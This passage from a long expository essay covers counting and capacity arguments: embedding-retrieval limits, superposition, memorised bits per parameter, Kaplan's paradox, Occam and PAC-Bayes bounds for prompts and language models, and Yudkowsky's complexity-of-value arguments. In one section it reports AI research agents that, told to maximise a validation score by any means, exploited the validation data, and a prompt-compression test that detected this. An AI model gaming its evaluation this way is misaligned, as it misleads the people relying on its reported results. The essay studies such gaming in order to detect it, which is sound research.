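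| 3 | 256 | 128 | 104 | 40.6% |
| 4 | 65,536 | 3,882 | 1,882 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 4,294,967,296 | 412,736 | 94,572 | 0.002% |

The two functions of two inputs that a threshold unit cannot compute are XOR ("exactly one input is on") and its opposite. To compute XOR with weights a and b and threshold t, either input alone must switch the unit on, so a ≥ t and b ≥ t. The unit must stay off when both inputs are off and the sum is 0, so t > 0. It follows that a + b ≥ 2t > t, so the unit also comes on when both inputs are on, which XOR does not allow. This holds for any values of a and b, so storing them with more digits does not help.

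Networks with more layers can compute XOR, but a similar counting argument applies to them if each unit's response consists of finitely many polynomial pieces, as in most networks in use. The number of ways such a network can sort N cases grows no faster than a power of N whose exponent depends on the network's size, while the number of concepts grows as 2^N.

A unit that responds with a sine wave is an exception. With one weight of unlimited precision, it can classify any number of suitably placed points in any way, because the weight's digits can store the label for each point. The objection holds for this unit in theory, but not for any unit that is built, because its weight has to be rounded.

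### Which sets of documents a search can return

Rounding also determines what a common kind of search engine can do. The engine uses an embedding model to turn each document and query into a vector of d numbers. It scores each document by the dot product of its vector with the query's (the sum of the products of matching numbers) and returns the highest-scoring documents. A query therefore picks out a set of documents, which makes it a concept over the collection.

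Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions, d, a model needs for every set of k documents out of n to have a query that returns it. They take all vectors to have length 1, and require each relevant document to outscore each irrelevant one by at least 2γ. If two queries return different sets, there are two documents that they score in opposite orders, each by a margin of at least 2γ, so the query vectors must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the queries therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ, so at most (1 + 1/γ)^d queries can return different sets.

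With γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider about standard, that makes 11^d queries, or less than 3.5 bits per dimension. Being able to return any pair from a million documents then takes at least 12 dimensions. Any set of 100 takes at least 425, and any set of 1,000 takes at least 3,296. Web-scale engines mostly use fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest embeddings in research have about 4,096. For sets of half a million documents, the minimum is about 289,000.

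Without a margin, the number of documents drops out entirely. To return any pair, number the documents t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give document t the vector (1, t, t^2, t^3, t^4). For the query that wants documents a and b, use the five coefficients of the polynomial

1/2 − (t − a)^2 (t − b)^2.

The dot product is the polynomial's value at t, which is 1/2 for documents a and b and at most −1/2 for every other document. Five numbers per document are therefore enough for any number of documents. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, trace the general result, that 2k + 1 dimensions suffice for sets of k documents, to work from 1985. But scaling the vectors to length 1 brings the scores close together. For pairs from a million documents, Bangachev and colleagues can guarantee a margin of only about 4 × 10^−26 in five dimensions, which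 is too small to use in 16-bit arithmetic.

They also show that on the order of k log(n/k) dimensions are necessary and sufficient to reach the best possible margin, which is about 1/(2√k). Weller and colleagues treat this kind of growth as a warning, while Bangachev and colleagues use it to explain why about 1,000 dimensions work so well for billions of documents. The mathematics is compatible with both views. Small sets need relatively few dimensions because the number grows only logarithmically with n, but no practical embedding can represent arbitrary large sets.

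The experiments are weaker evidence of a limit. Weller and colleagues first let an optimiser adjust the vectors directly, with no language involved, and found that representing all pairs from 100 documents took more than 18 dimensions, although the bound is only 4. This result is specific to one training method. When Bangachev and colleagues replaced the InfoNCE loss with a sigmoid loss, training reached a positive margin in far fewer dimensions.

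Weller and colleagues then built a test called LIMIT out of 50,000 short documents listing what various people like. Each of the 1,000 queries asks who likes some item and has two right answers, and together the queries cover nearly every possible pair of just 46 documents. Leading embedding models struggled to place even 20 per cent of the right documents in their top 100. When they had only the 46 documents to search, their top 20 results still missed some right answers. The capacity bound can't explain that failure, because freely adjusted vectors can handle those 46 documents in 12 dimensions and the models had between 1,024 and 4,096.

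Later work agrees. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) notes that the theory does not imply that LIMIT itself needs a large dimension, and *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) cites experiments that put the difficulty down to other causes, such as general failures of learning. (Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries at once, answered every query correctly.)

### Features in superposition

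A layer inside a network has to compute with its vectors as well as store information in them, and computing takes far more resources. A feature is a property that a network detects, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. If each feature had its own neuron, n neurons could handle only n features. In superposition, a network handles more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction, meaning a pattern of activity across many neurons.

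Only n directions in n dimensions can be exactly perpendicular to each other, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with n. Features represented by nearly perpendicular directions interfere little if few are active at once, so n neurons can represent exponentially many features.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) shows that this doesn't carry over to computing. In one of the paper's tasks, the inputs are m features that are on or off, and each of the m′ outputs is on when both inputs in a particular pair are on. The network has to handle any ordered list of m′ different pairs, and only its parameters may change from one list to another, so the parameters must encode the list. With 1,000 inputs there are 499,500 pairs, so a list of 1,000 pairs takes about 18,900 bits. At 8 bits per parameter, the network needs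 at least about 2,360 parameters, roughly the number in a 49 × 49 weight matrix.

In general, the parameters need on the order of m′ log m′ bits. So if the number of layers and the number of bits per parameter are fixed, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n such features, which is far more than n but far less than exponential in n. Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to this limit when only a few inputs are on at a time.

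The proof doesn't depend on how the network works, because Adler and Shavit let the network be any function of the parameters and the input, even one that no computer could evaluate. They also extend the bound to networks that are wrong on a fixed share of inputs below one half, by treating the functions as code words in an error-correcting code. If two functions differ on more than twice that share of inputs, no single setting of the parameters can represent both.

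The bound depends on the requirement to cover every list, because a designer could build one particular list into the network and use no parameters for it. The sharpest version also requires the outputs to be in a stated order, and Adler and Shavit warn that it may overstate the limits on tasks where the order doesn't matter.

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares Adler and Shavit's near-quadratic capacity with a design by Hänni and colleagues that handles about d^(3/2) features with d neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cautions that the choice between exact and approximate readout does not alone explain such differences in capacity.

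The counting argument also doesn't let us infer what a trained network does from its width. According to *The Ball and the Box* (2026), several mechanisms are consistent with having far fewer neurons than features. The paper also shows that a layer can have an average error rate below 10^−21 and still fail on most inputs, so a low average error does not establish that the layer computes all its features correctly.

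### How many bits a parameter holds

A 16-bit parameter can't contribute more than 16 bits, but a trained network may use far fewer. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how many bits are used in GPT-2-style networks with 100,000 to 20 million parameters. They trained the networks on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each sequence therefore carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits and has no pattern to learn, so a network can predict it better than chance only by remembering it. They calculated how much a network had memorized by taking the total number of bits in the data and subtracting the number needed to encode the data with the trained network's help.

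As the datasets grew, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A network of 6.86 million parameters held about 25 million bits, the content of about 36,000 sequences. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average stored per parameter only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so nearly all the added precision stored no data. For comparison, Cover's result gives 2 bits per weight for a single threshold unit, because with two points per weight the unit can still produce half of all the ways of sorting the points into two classes.

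Other measurements give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites about 2 bits per parameter from an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li with invented biographies. On random data, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds 0.78 to 0.83 bits, and *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) finds between 0.5 and 1. Some of the spread comes from differences in the amount of training. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, the figure fell to 1 bit when each fact appeared 100 times in training instead of 1,000. In all these studies, the total number of bits stored grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

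In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) dispute that proportion. They trained one-layer networks on random facts of the form (Paris, capital of, France), with up to 40,000 passes over the data, and searched for the narrowest network that learned every fact. Across datasets of 45 to 49,920 facts, the necessary width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, N, so the number of parameters in the layer itself grew only as (log N)².

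That would break the capacity bound if those parameters held everything, because N random facts contain on the order of N log N bits. But each network also has an embedding table with a row of numbers for each entity, and in this set-up the table grows with N. Basareh and colleagues report its parameters separately. Including them makes the total grow roughly as N log N, as the bound requires. The layer can therefore be surprisingly small, but by the counting argument, most of the information must then be in the embedding table.

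A measured capacity can't replace B in an impossibility proof. Morris and colleagues point out that gradient descent may not find the best parameter setting, so their measurements give only a lower bound on what a network can store. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model with 8 billion parameters would store 29 billion bits, but a proof that it cannot represent something must allow for all 128 billion.

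### Kaplan's paradox

Philosophers have made a similar argument about thought, using infinite collections instead of bits. A possible world is a complete way that things could have been, and many logicians identify a proposition with the set of worlds in which it is true. The philosopher David Kaplan noticed that this conflicts with a natural idea about thinking. For any proposition, it seems possible that at noon somebody is thinking it and nobody is thinking anything else. Lindström calls this the Principle of Plenitude. If it holds, each proposition has a world of its own, so there must be at least as many worlds as sets of worlds. This is impossible, because Cantor proved that any collection, finite or infinite, has more subsets than members.

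If the 24 tennis days were the only worlds, and each contained one thought, people could think of at most 24 of the 16,777,216 sets of days.

David Lewis accepted the count but rejected the principle. In *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), he argued that only a tiny minority of sets of worlds could be the content of anyone's thought. On his view, a thought has its content because of the part it plays in the thinker's life, and nothing a thinker could do would single out a patternless set. This claim about the capacity of minds in general may be too narrow as a reply to Kaplan, because the property of propositions in Kaplan's formula need not be the property of being thought. It could be one that doesn't depend on what minds can do.

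Kaplan preferred to sort propositions into orders, so that no statement is about all of them. C. Anthony Anderson objected in 2009 that nobody can then state that all propositions have orders. Bueno, Menzel and Zalta (2014), in *Worlds and Propositions Set Free*, deny that there is a genuine paradox. *Kaplan's Sentence*, a post on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, concludes only that the possibilities are not what we might have thought.

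The paradox may not be about size. Uzquiano (2018) points out that the negation of Kaplan's formula is a theorem of a simple logic, and that the derivation seems to involve no counting. However many worlds there are, the Principle of Plenitude fails for the proposition that somebody at noon is thinking something false. If that were the only proposition anybody was thinking at noon, it would be true exactly if it were false. Lewis's claim about most sets may still be right, but the paradox is weak evidence for it.

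### Naming a function that the count excludes

The awkward proposition is unusual because we can identify it. Capacity bounds show that a model cannot represent most functions, but they rarely identify any of these functions. Weller and colleagues say they know from their own theorem that some combinations of documents must fail, but they can't predict which types.

Shannon's 1949 bound implies that a typical function of 1,000 inputs needs about 10^298 gates. But for functions that people can define explicitly and check with reasonable effort, the best proven lower bound for unrestricted circuits is still only a little over three gates per input, or a few thousand gates for 1,000 inputs.

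A hard function is easy to describe if we don't care what it does. One example is the first function of 20 inputs, when these functions are listed in order of their outputs, that no circuit of 26,214 gates computes. Like "the first set of days that the tennis format cannot express", this description picks out exactly one thing. But nobody has a use for this function, and finding it by brute force would mean checking up to 2^874,000 circuits.

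In the 1990s, Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich gave a reason to expect useful cases to be difficult. Suppose a large share of functions have some property, a computer can check for it efficiently from a function's full table of outputs, and no function with a small circuit has it. Such a property would separate truly random functions from pseudorandom ones, which have small circuits but look random. Most cryptographers believe that some pseudorandom functions pass every efficient test. If they are right, no such property exists, and a proof that a particular function is hard has to work in some other way.

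Proofs of this kind exist for sufficiently restricted machines. The three inequalities above show that a threshold unit cannot compute XOR. Johan Håstad proved in the 1980s that circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates need exponentially many gates to compute whether the number of 1s in their input is odd. Both proofs rely on the structure of the machine and stop applying when that structure changes. Adding a second layer of threshold units makes it possible to compute XOR, and a chain of n − 1 XOR gates computes whether the number of 1s in n input bits is odd.

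A counting argument cannot show that a language model lacks the concept of honesty. Even if most concepts have no parameter setting that represents them, every concept anyone has ever named could still have one. To rule out honesty, someone would have to specify exactly which cases count as honest and then prove that no parameter setting of that particular design represents the concept, using something like the three inequalities for XOR.

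## Using the scarcity of short rules to learn from data

A small class of rules limits what a learner can represent, but it also makes a bad rule unlikely to fit a lot of data by luck. When every concept is available, as it was to the unbiased learner with its three tennis days, many bad concepts always fit the data.

### The Occam bound

Suppose we fix a finite class of rules, H, before seeing any data. We then draw m correctly labelled examples independently from one distribution and choose a rule from H that classifies them all correctly. We call a rule bad if it misclassifies more than a fraction ε of cases from that distribution.

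A bad rule classifies one random example correctly with probability less than 1 − ε, and m independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. H contains at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is less than |H| × e^(−εm). To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have

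m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

The bound gets its name from *Occam's razor* (1987), by Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues. For 2^100 rules (about 10^30), an error of 5 per cent and a 1 per cent risk of failure, ln|H| is 69.3 and ln(1/δ) is 4.6. Dividing their sum by 0.05 gives about 1,480 examples. Each extra bit of rule length requires only about 14 more.

No program can find the shortest rule in general, but the learner doesn't need it. Blumer and colleagues showed that any efficient method of finding a nearly shortest consistent rule is enough for efficient learning. The rule can get longer as the data grow, as long as its length grows more slowly than the number of examples. For example, if the method always finds a rule of at most 20√m bits from m examples, about 77,000 examples are enough for the same error and risk. A rule that lists the label of every example uses at least m bits, so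 no number of examples satisfies the bound.

The class of all concepts fails for the same reason. Over N cases it has 2^N members, so the bound requires about 14N examples. For concepts over forty attributes, that is about 15 trillion examples, when there are only 1.1 trillion cases.

Most rules make a few mistakes even on the data used to choose them. A result called Hoeffding's inequality handles this. The chance that a rule's error rate on n independent examples is more than t below its true error rate is at most e^(−2nt²). The union bound then gives, for every rule in H at once,

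true error ≤ observed error + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

This version needs more examples. With 2^100 rules and 1,480 examples, the allowance is 16 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 takes about 14,800 examples.

### Making each rule pay for its own length

So far, we have given every rule an equal share of the risk δ. We can instead give rule h a share P(h), as long as the shares add up to at most 1. The same proof works, with ln(1/P(h)) in place of ln|H|. If the rules have a prefix-free code, we can set P(h) = 2^−L, where L is the rule's length in bits, because Kraft's inequality keeps the sum at most 1 even when H is infinite. The guarantee then requires about 370 examples for a 20-bit rule that fits all the data, and about 14,000 for a 1,000-bit rule.

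These weights don't have to represent anyone's beliefs. The machine V, which gave a 900-bit program a one-bit name, yields a valid bound if we chose V before seeing the data. If the language is a poor choice, the rules that turn out to fit the data have long descriptions, which makes the bound useless but still valid.

That also means the theorem doesn't favour short rules as such. Cosma Shalizi, in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), objects to the common idea that such results explain or even prove Occam's razor. Suppose we toss a coin a million times, write down the results, and consider only programs that begin with this record and continue with any 100 bits. Each program is over a million bits long, but there are only 2^100 of them, so 1,480 examples are enough, the same number as for programs of 100 bits.

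δ is also not the probability that the chosen rule is bad. Suppose every rule in H is bad. In fewer than 1 per cent of samples, one of them will fit all 1,480 examples, but any rule that does so is certain to be bad. To calculate the probability that a rule is good given that it fits, we need to know how probable good rules were before we saw the examples.

### Prompts as rules

Text prompts are easy to count as rules because each consists of a few tokens from a fixed vocabulary. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) applied the bound to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. To turn CLIP into a classifier, people write a prompt for each class ("This is a dog", "This is a cat"), and CLIP assigns each image to the class whose prompt matches it best. People tune these prompts on the training images, yet the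 prompts do nearly as well on new images.

With 10 classes, 10 tokens per prompt and a vocabulary of 49,408 tokens, a full set of prompts takes about 1,560 bits. For 50,000 images, the equal-weights bound allows a gap of up to about 10 percentage points between training and test error. Akinwande and colleagues get a tighter bound by weighting each prompt by its probability under LLaMA-7B, a language model. Their bound is a simple case of a PAC-Bayes bound, which loosens as the learner's final choice departs further from weights fixed in advance.

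| Dataset | Training error | Test error | Bound, equal weights | Bound, language-model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.3% | 2.8% | 12.8% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.2% | 18.0% | 47.1% | 26.6% |
| ImageNet | 24.3% | 25.6% | 44.8% | 31.9% |

The best earlier bound for ImageNet that didn't use part of the data to set the weights was 93 per cent. Prompts do so much better because CLIP's own parameters, which were fixed before the examples were seen, are part of the decoder and don't count towards the length of the message. This requires that CLIP never trained on the images used to tune the prompts, which Akinwande and colleagues could not verify because its training data are not public. They also acknowledge that the bound doesn't explain why good prompts exist for CLIP.

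With 20 images per class, the equal-weights bound for CIFAR-10 rises to 168 per cent, which is vacuous, meaning that it guarantees no more than we would know without any data. The language-model weights lower the bound to 63 per cent, while the true error is 14 per cent. A vacuous bound is not evidence that a rule is bad, since a standard linear classifier on CLIP's image features had a bound of 259 per cent but a true error of only 4 per cent.

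*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) proves that a prompt's performance carries over to new cases if the number of examples is much larger than the prompt's length. It also proves that performance may not carry over once the length exceeds the order of the number of examples, because there are then enough prompts for each sample to have its own.

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) used short prompts to test whether AI research agents were overfitting. One agent, the explorer, improved a model by repeatedly checking it against a validation set. A second agent compressed the explorer's strategy into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens. A fresh agent, the reproducer, then tried to rebuild the model from only the prompt and the training data, so any information it received from the validation set had to come through the prompt.

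Across eight datasets, 32 tokens were enough to recover most of the performance. One language-modelling strategy still worked at 16 tokens but failed at 8. When Bertran and colleagues instead gave explorers access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, the validation score was more than 10 per cent better than the score on held-out data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. These gains disappeared in the reproduction. The test flagged every exploiting checkpoint and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of the others.

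I find this experiment more convincing than the bound behind it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, the guarantee for a 32-token prompt allows a gap of about 20 points. It also covers only the reproducer's model, not the explorer's, and assumes that the reproducer has no information about the validation examples from elsewhere.

### Bounds for whole language models

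If we describe a rule by a language model's weights instead of a prompt, the description takes billions of bits. The solution is to find a shorter description of the trained model. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) traces this approach to Zhou and colleagues (2019), who reasoned that a model should generalise well if it still performs well with fewer trained parameters or coarser weights.

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) produced the first generalization bounds better than random guessing for language models. They used the length-weighted prior, with a model's compressed size as its length, and treated each document as one independent example. To make the description short enough, they trained only a short list of numbers, which a fixed random transformation expanded into changes to the weights of a small GPT-2 model. They also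 mixed a little uniform guessing into the model's predictions, because otherwise a single token given almost no probability could make the loss arbitrarily large.

The compressed model had a bound of 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. Its actual loss on new text was 10.53, and it often wrote ungrammatical sentences. The ordinary model had a loss of only 4.35, but its bound was a useless 70.76. So the useful bound applied to a much worse model than the one people wanted to use.

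A training set has far more tokens than documents, but tokens in the same document aren't independent. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) handled this dependence with an inequality for sequences in which each step may depend on earlier ones, and they used 1.2 trillion tokens. LLaMA2-70B, a model that people actually used, takes about 140 billion bits when rounded to 2 bits per parameter, or one bit for every nine tokens. Its bound was 6.39 bits per token, against 14.97 for random guessing. The 7-billion-parameter version had a better bound, 4.28, because the saving in length outweighed its worse fit.

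The drawback is a narrower guarantee, which covers new draws of the next token for the contexts in the sample but doesn't cover different contexts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that it is still informative because many contexts allow several plausible next tokens, so a model can't predict new draws just by remembering the old ones.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tightened the token-level bound by accounting for how much the loss varies between tokens. In a typical case with 20 training tokens per parameter and 3 bits per parameter, the compressed model's expected loss exceeds the original's training loss by at most about 2.6 bits per token. The bound improves as models grow, because the loss varies less and rounding does less damage. But Finzi and colleagues say they have not explained why trained models are so compressible.

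Rounding also uses bits for every parameter, even those that hold nothing useful. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a model by the choices made during its training. A student model generates numbered batches of text, and a teacher model, typically one training on real data, picks one for the student to learn from. Anyone with the initial student, the random seed and the numbers of the chosen batches can rebuild the final student. If the student and teacher already agree, recording a choice takes almost no bits.

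This takes about 1 bit per parameter for models trained with the usual balance of size and data. The resulting bounds for billion-parameter models beat those from 4-bit rounding, even on the assumption that rounding does no damage at all. At equal loss, larger models also had *shorter* descriptions. A parameter count is therefore a poor estimate of how complicated a rule a model has learned. (For the same reason, counting every function a network could represent would lead us to expect overfitting that mostly doesn't happen.)

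When training starts from an existing model, the description only has to cover what training changed. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a method that can reduce the change to a single trainable number. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts selections of concepts inside the model. By its formula, describing a choice of up to 50 concepts from 10,000 takes at most about 454 bits. The bound also includes a term for whatever those concepts fail to capture.

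### Feldman's amoebas

In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, Jacob Feldman (2000) tested whether people also learn short rules more easily, using pictures of amoebas that differed in three or four yes-or-no features, such as the size and shape of their nuclei. He measured a concept's length by the number of feature mentions, or literals, in its shortest formula using "and", "or" and "not". For example, "A and B, or A and not B" has length 1 because it reduces to "A", while "A and B, or not A and not B" can't be shortened and has length 4.

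The experiment covered 41 types of concept, in six groups of 20 to 57 people. Participants saw all the amoebas on one screen, sorted into examples and non-examples, and then classified them one at a time. They made more mistakes on concepts with longer formulas. They also did better when the examples were the smaller of the two sets. Together, these effects explained about half the variance.

Feldman also pointed to six types of concept that Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins had studied in 1961. He gave their lengths as 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which exactly matched their order of difficulty. The first was easiest, then the second, then the next three about equally, then the last. But he had found the formulas by heuristic methods, and two were too long. The third type consists of the cases 000, 001, 010 and 101, where the digits are the values of A, B and C in order. "Neither A nor C, or C but not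 B" describes it in four literals instead of six. The fourth type, "at most one of A, B and C", takes five.

Formula length therefore no longer matches difficulty exactly. The formulas for the second and third types are equally long, but people find the third type harder. The formulas for the third and fourth types differ in length, but people find these types about equally hard. Ronaldo Vigo published corrections of this kind in 2006, and Lafond, Lacouture and Mineau revised the list of formulas in 2007.

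The result also depends on the language used to write the rules. The hardest of the six types contains the cases with an even number of features present. If the language has a word for "exactly one of these two", this type takes only three literals and becomes one of the easier ones. The difficulty people have with it is therefore some evidence about which language fits human learning, at least when the objects being classified are amoebas.

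Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, called the result important but asked how far it would extend beyond Boolean concepts. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, reported that description length also accounted well for how people learned a range of two-dimensional categories. In the amoeba experiment, though, participants had already seen every case with its label, so it measured how well they could take in and remember a sorting, not how well they could extend a rule to new cases.

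### Agreement on similar cases

When the Occam bound applies, it implies only that the learned rule rarely disagrees with the labels on cases from the same distribution, not that the learner has found the intended concept.

Suppose every dog in a set of photographs is on grass, and no other animal is. "Contains a dog" and "contains an animal on grass" both fit perfectly. If future photographs come from the same source, the bound's guarantee holds for both rules, and more photographs won't distinguish them. But the rules give opposite answers for a photograph of a dog on a beach. Goodman's "green" and "grue" likewise both fit every emerald observed so far but disagree about emeralds not yet observed.

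Rare cases are nearly as bad. If one case in 10,000 is unusual in some way, a rule can be wrong about all such cases and still have an error of only 0.01 per cent. With 2^100 rules, the bound requires about 740,000 examples to get the error below that, instead of 1,480. If the unusual cases never come up in the distribution, no number of examples is enough to rule out such a rule.

A further limitation for language models is that the bound applies to how well a model predicts natural text. Finzi and colleagues note that the quality of the text the model generates may matter more. For example, we can't tell from a model's low next-token loss on web pages whether it will answer a question honestly.

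## Asking whether a goal has a short statement

The Occam bound is useful when some short rule fits the data. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued since 2007 that no short rule fits human values, so anyone who gives a powerful machine a simple goal will get something they didn't want.

### The Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a small time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. The user can also set a different chance of a reset for each outcome. If the chance of a reset is 99 per cent after heads and 1 per cent after tails, a fair coin comes up tails 99 times in 100.

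The user's mother is trapped in a burning building. The pump doesn't take instructions in English, so the user identifies her with a photograph and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the building's centre. The gas main then explodes and hurls her body into the sky. If the user forbids explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. With each further patch, the user adds a verdict on one more possible course of events, so the wish turns into a table of verdicts on all of them. The user cares about, among other things, her life, her health, her state of mind and, to a lesser degree, the family dog.

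Yudkowsky grants that a finite message could describe all the judgements a person would make, because a brain is not infinitely complicated. But a finite message can still be long, and he concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

How badly the same flawed wish goes wrong depends on how strongly the pump favours distance. Suppose firefighters have a one in two chance of carrying her 50 metres from the centre, and an explosion that throws her 200 metres has a one in a million chance of happening. If the chance of avoiding a reset is proportional to her distance, the explosion gains only a factor of four on the rescue, which is still 125,000 times as likely. If that chance instead grows tenfold with every metre, the explosion gains a factor of 10^150 and is almost certain.

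In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky stresses that the essay is about how much information has to go into what a machine wants. It doesn't claim that a very intelligent machine would fail to understand or predict human values. If the machine already has the relevant concepts, pointing to them may take far fewer bits than defining them.

### Complexity and fragility

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a short conference paper, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), which recommends that machines learn human values in detail and inherit them, because no simple design would work. The longer version is titled *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*. The argument involves two claims that people often conflate. Complexity is the claim that no short program expresses human values, and fragility is the claim that leaving out one part of them ruins the result.

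The usual evidence for complexity is a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things that people value for their own sake. It includes life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and novelty. The encyclopedia entry *Complexity of value* makes the claim testable by stating that nobody could encode Frankena's list in one page of Python code. The list's many items don't seem to reduce to one another, and most seem to have no short definition. The entry concedes that nobody can settle the claim without first settling what makes something valuable. If careful reflection would lead people to care only about pleasure, for example, the list would shrink to one item, though defining "pleasure" might still take a long program.

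Yudkowsky's best-known example of the fragility of value is boredom. An agent with every human value except the desire for novelty might find the best experience and repeat it for ever. One commenter on the 2011 paper objected that any efficient optimiser shows boredom while much of its search space is unexplored. Another asked whether that was like saying that optimisers feel hunger if they need to eat to live. The comparison is good because an agent that explores only to find the best experience has no reason to continue once further search is unlikely to be worth the resources it uses.

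The length of the program needed to state a goal doesn't determine how much value is lost when part of the goal is omitted. Suppose an agent divides 100 units of resources among ten goods, and each good contributes the square root of the amount it receives. If total value is the sum of the ten contributions, the best division gives a value of 31.6. An agent whose goal omits one of the goods divides everything among the other nine and still gets 30, a loss of about 5 per cent. If total value is the product of the contributions, the same omission reduces it to zero. The programs for the two goals differ by about one symbol, so length doesn't explain the difference in loss. A goal that adds up 30,000 small, unrelated preferences takes a long program, but omitting one of them loses almost no value.

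Omitting a variable from an objective can also have a worse result than leaving that variable at zero. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out that an optimiser will often set the omitted variables to extreme values if doing so improves the included ones even slightly.

### From most goals to this one

The counting theorem implies that a goal chosen at random is likely to be complex. Suppose a life either has or lacks each of 30 goods, and a goal specifies which combinations are acceptable. There are 2^30 combinations, about 1.07 billion, so a typical goal takes about 1.07 billion bits to state. A page of Python with 50 lines of 60 characters, at 8 bits each, holds 24,000 bits.

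But human values are not a random choice from that list. Most goals on it have no pattern, and would reject a life with 20 of the goods but accept the same life without health. We can exclude these by requiring that adding a good never makes an acceptable life unacceptable. A goal that accepts every combination of more than 15 goods and none with fewer than 15 meets this requirement, whichever of the 155,117,520 combinations of exactly 15 it accepts. So at least 2^155,117,520 goals meet it, and a typical one takes at least about 155 million bits to specify. But "at least 20 of the 30" also meets it and takes one line of code. Each regularity we know of in human values shrinks the list of candidates, and we can't use the theorem to decide how many of them to require.

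A better argument starts with where the values came from. If evolution and history settled 30,000 independent questions about what people care about, each equally likely to go either way, there are 2^30,000 equally likely results. The chance that the actual one can be described in a page of 24,000 bits is then less than one in 2^5,999. But the questions may not be independent. Fondness for one's own children, for other people's children and for puppies could be three separate accidents, or three effects of one mechanism. A long list of things people value may therefore still have a short description, as a long list of digits of π does.

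The older LessWrong Wiki entry *Complexity of value* goes further and infers that a random artificial general intelligence is highly unlikely to maximise human values, because those values have high Kolmogorov complexity. Even if they do, the inference depends on what "random" means. If it means drawn from the length-weighted prior, the inference is sound for values that take a million bits to specify, but a developer who trains a system on human judgements is not drawing from that prior.

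### The genome as an upper bound

The length of any full description of human values is an upper limit on their complexity. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each one of four letters, or 2 bits, so it takes about 6 billion bits. People grow from genomes, but 6 billion bits is an upper limit for human values only if the genome fully describes them.

The genome alone isn't a full description, though. Write g for the genome, e for the environment a person grows up in and v for the person's values. Up to a small correction,

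K(v) ≤ K(g) + K(e | g) + K(v | g, e).

The tempting conclusion drops the last two terms.

A similar dispute arose about the brain as a whole. In 2010 the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes and that half of this concerns the brain. He concluded that the brain's design is comparable to a million lines of code. The biologist PZ Myers replied that the genome is not a program for a brain, because what grows from it depends on the cell that reads it, how thousands of proteins fold and interact, and the brain's surroundings as it develops. Kurzweil answered that he had used the genome only to estimate how much information the design contains and had not proposed deriving a brain from it.

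Part of Myers's objection matters little for description length. Protein folding follows from physics, and Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so a short program could in principle simulate it, however slowly. The program also needs a description of the egg cell, but this adds a limited amount to its length. The environment is harder to dismiss. Someone who hears 10 million words a year for 20 years, at about 10 bits a word, receives 2 billion bits from speech alone. Almost any ordinary upbringing produces the values that nearly all people share, so a program for those values can simulate whichever upbringing is shortest to describe. A program for one person's values must include whatever in that person's history affected those values.

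A total of 6 billion bits would fill 250,000 pages of Python, so the bound is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim that human values have no short statement. But the bound counts against the claim that human values are too complicated for any machine to hold, since even an 8-billion-parameter model has room for 128 billion bits.

The term K(v | g, e) also includes the length of the code that works out what the person values, after the program has simulated the whole person.

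### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

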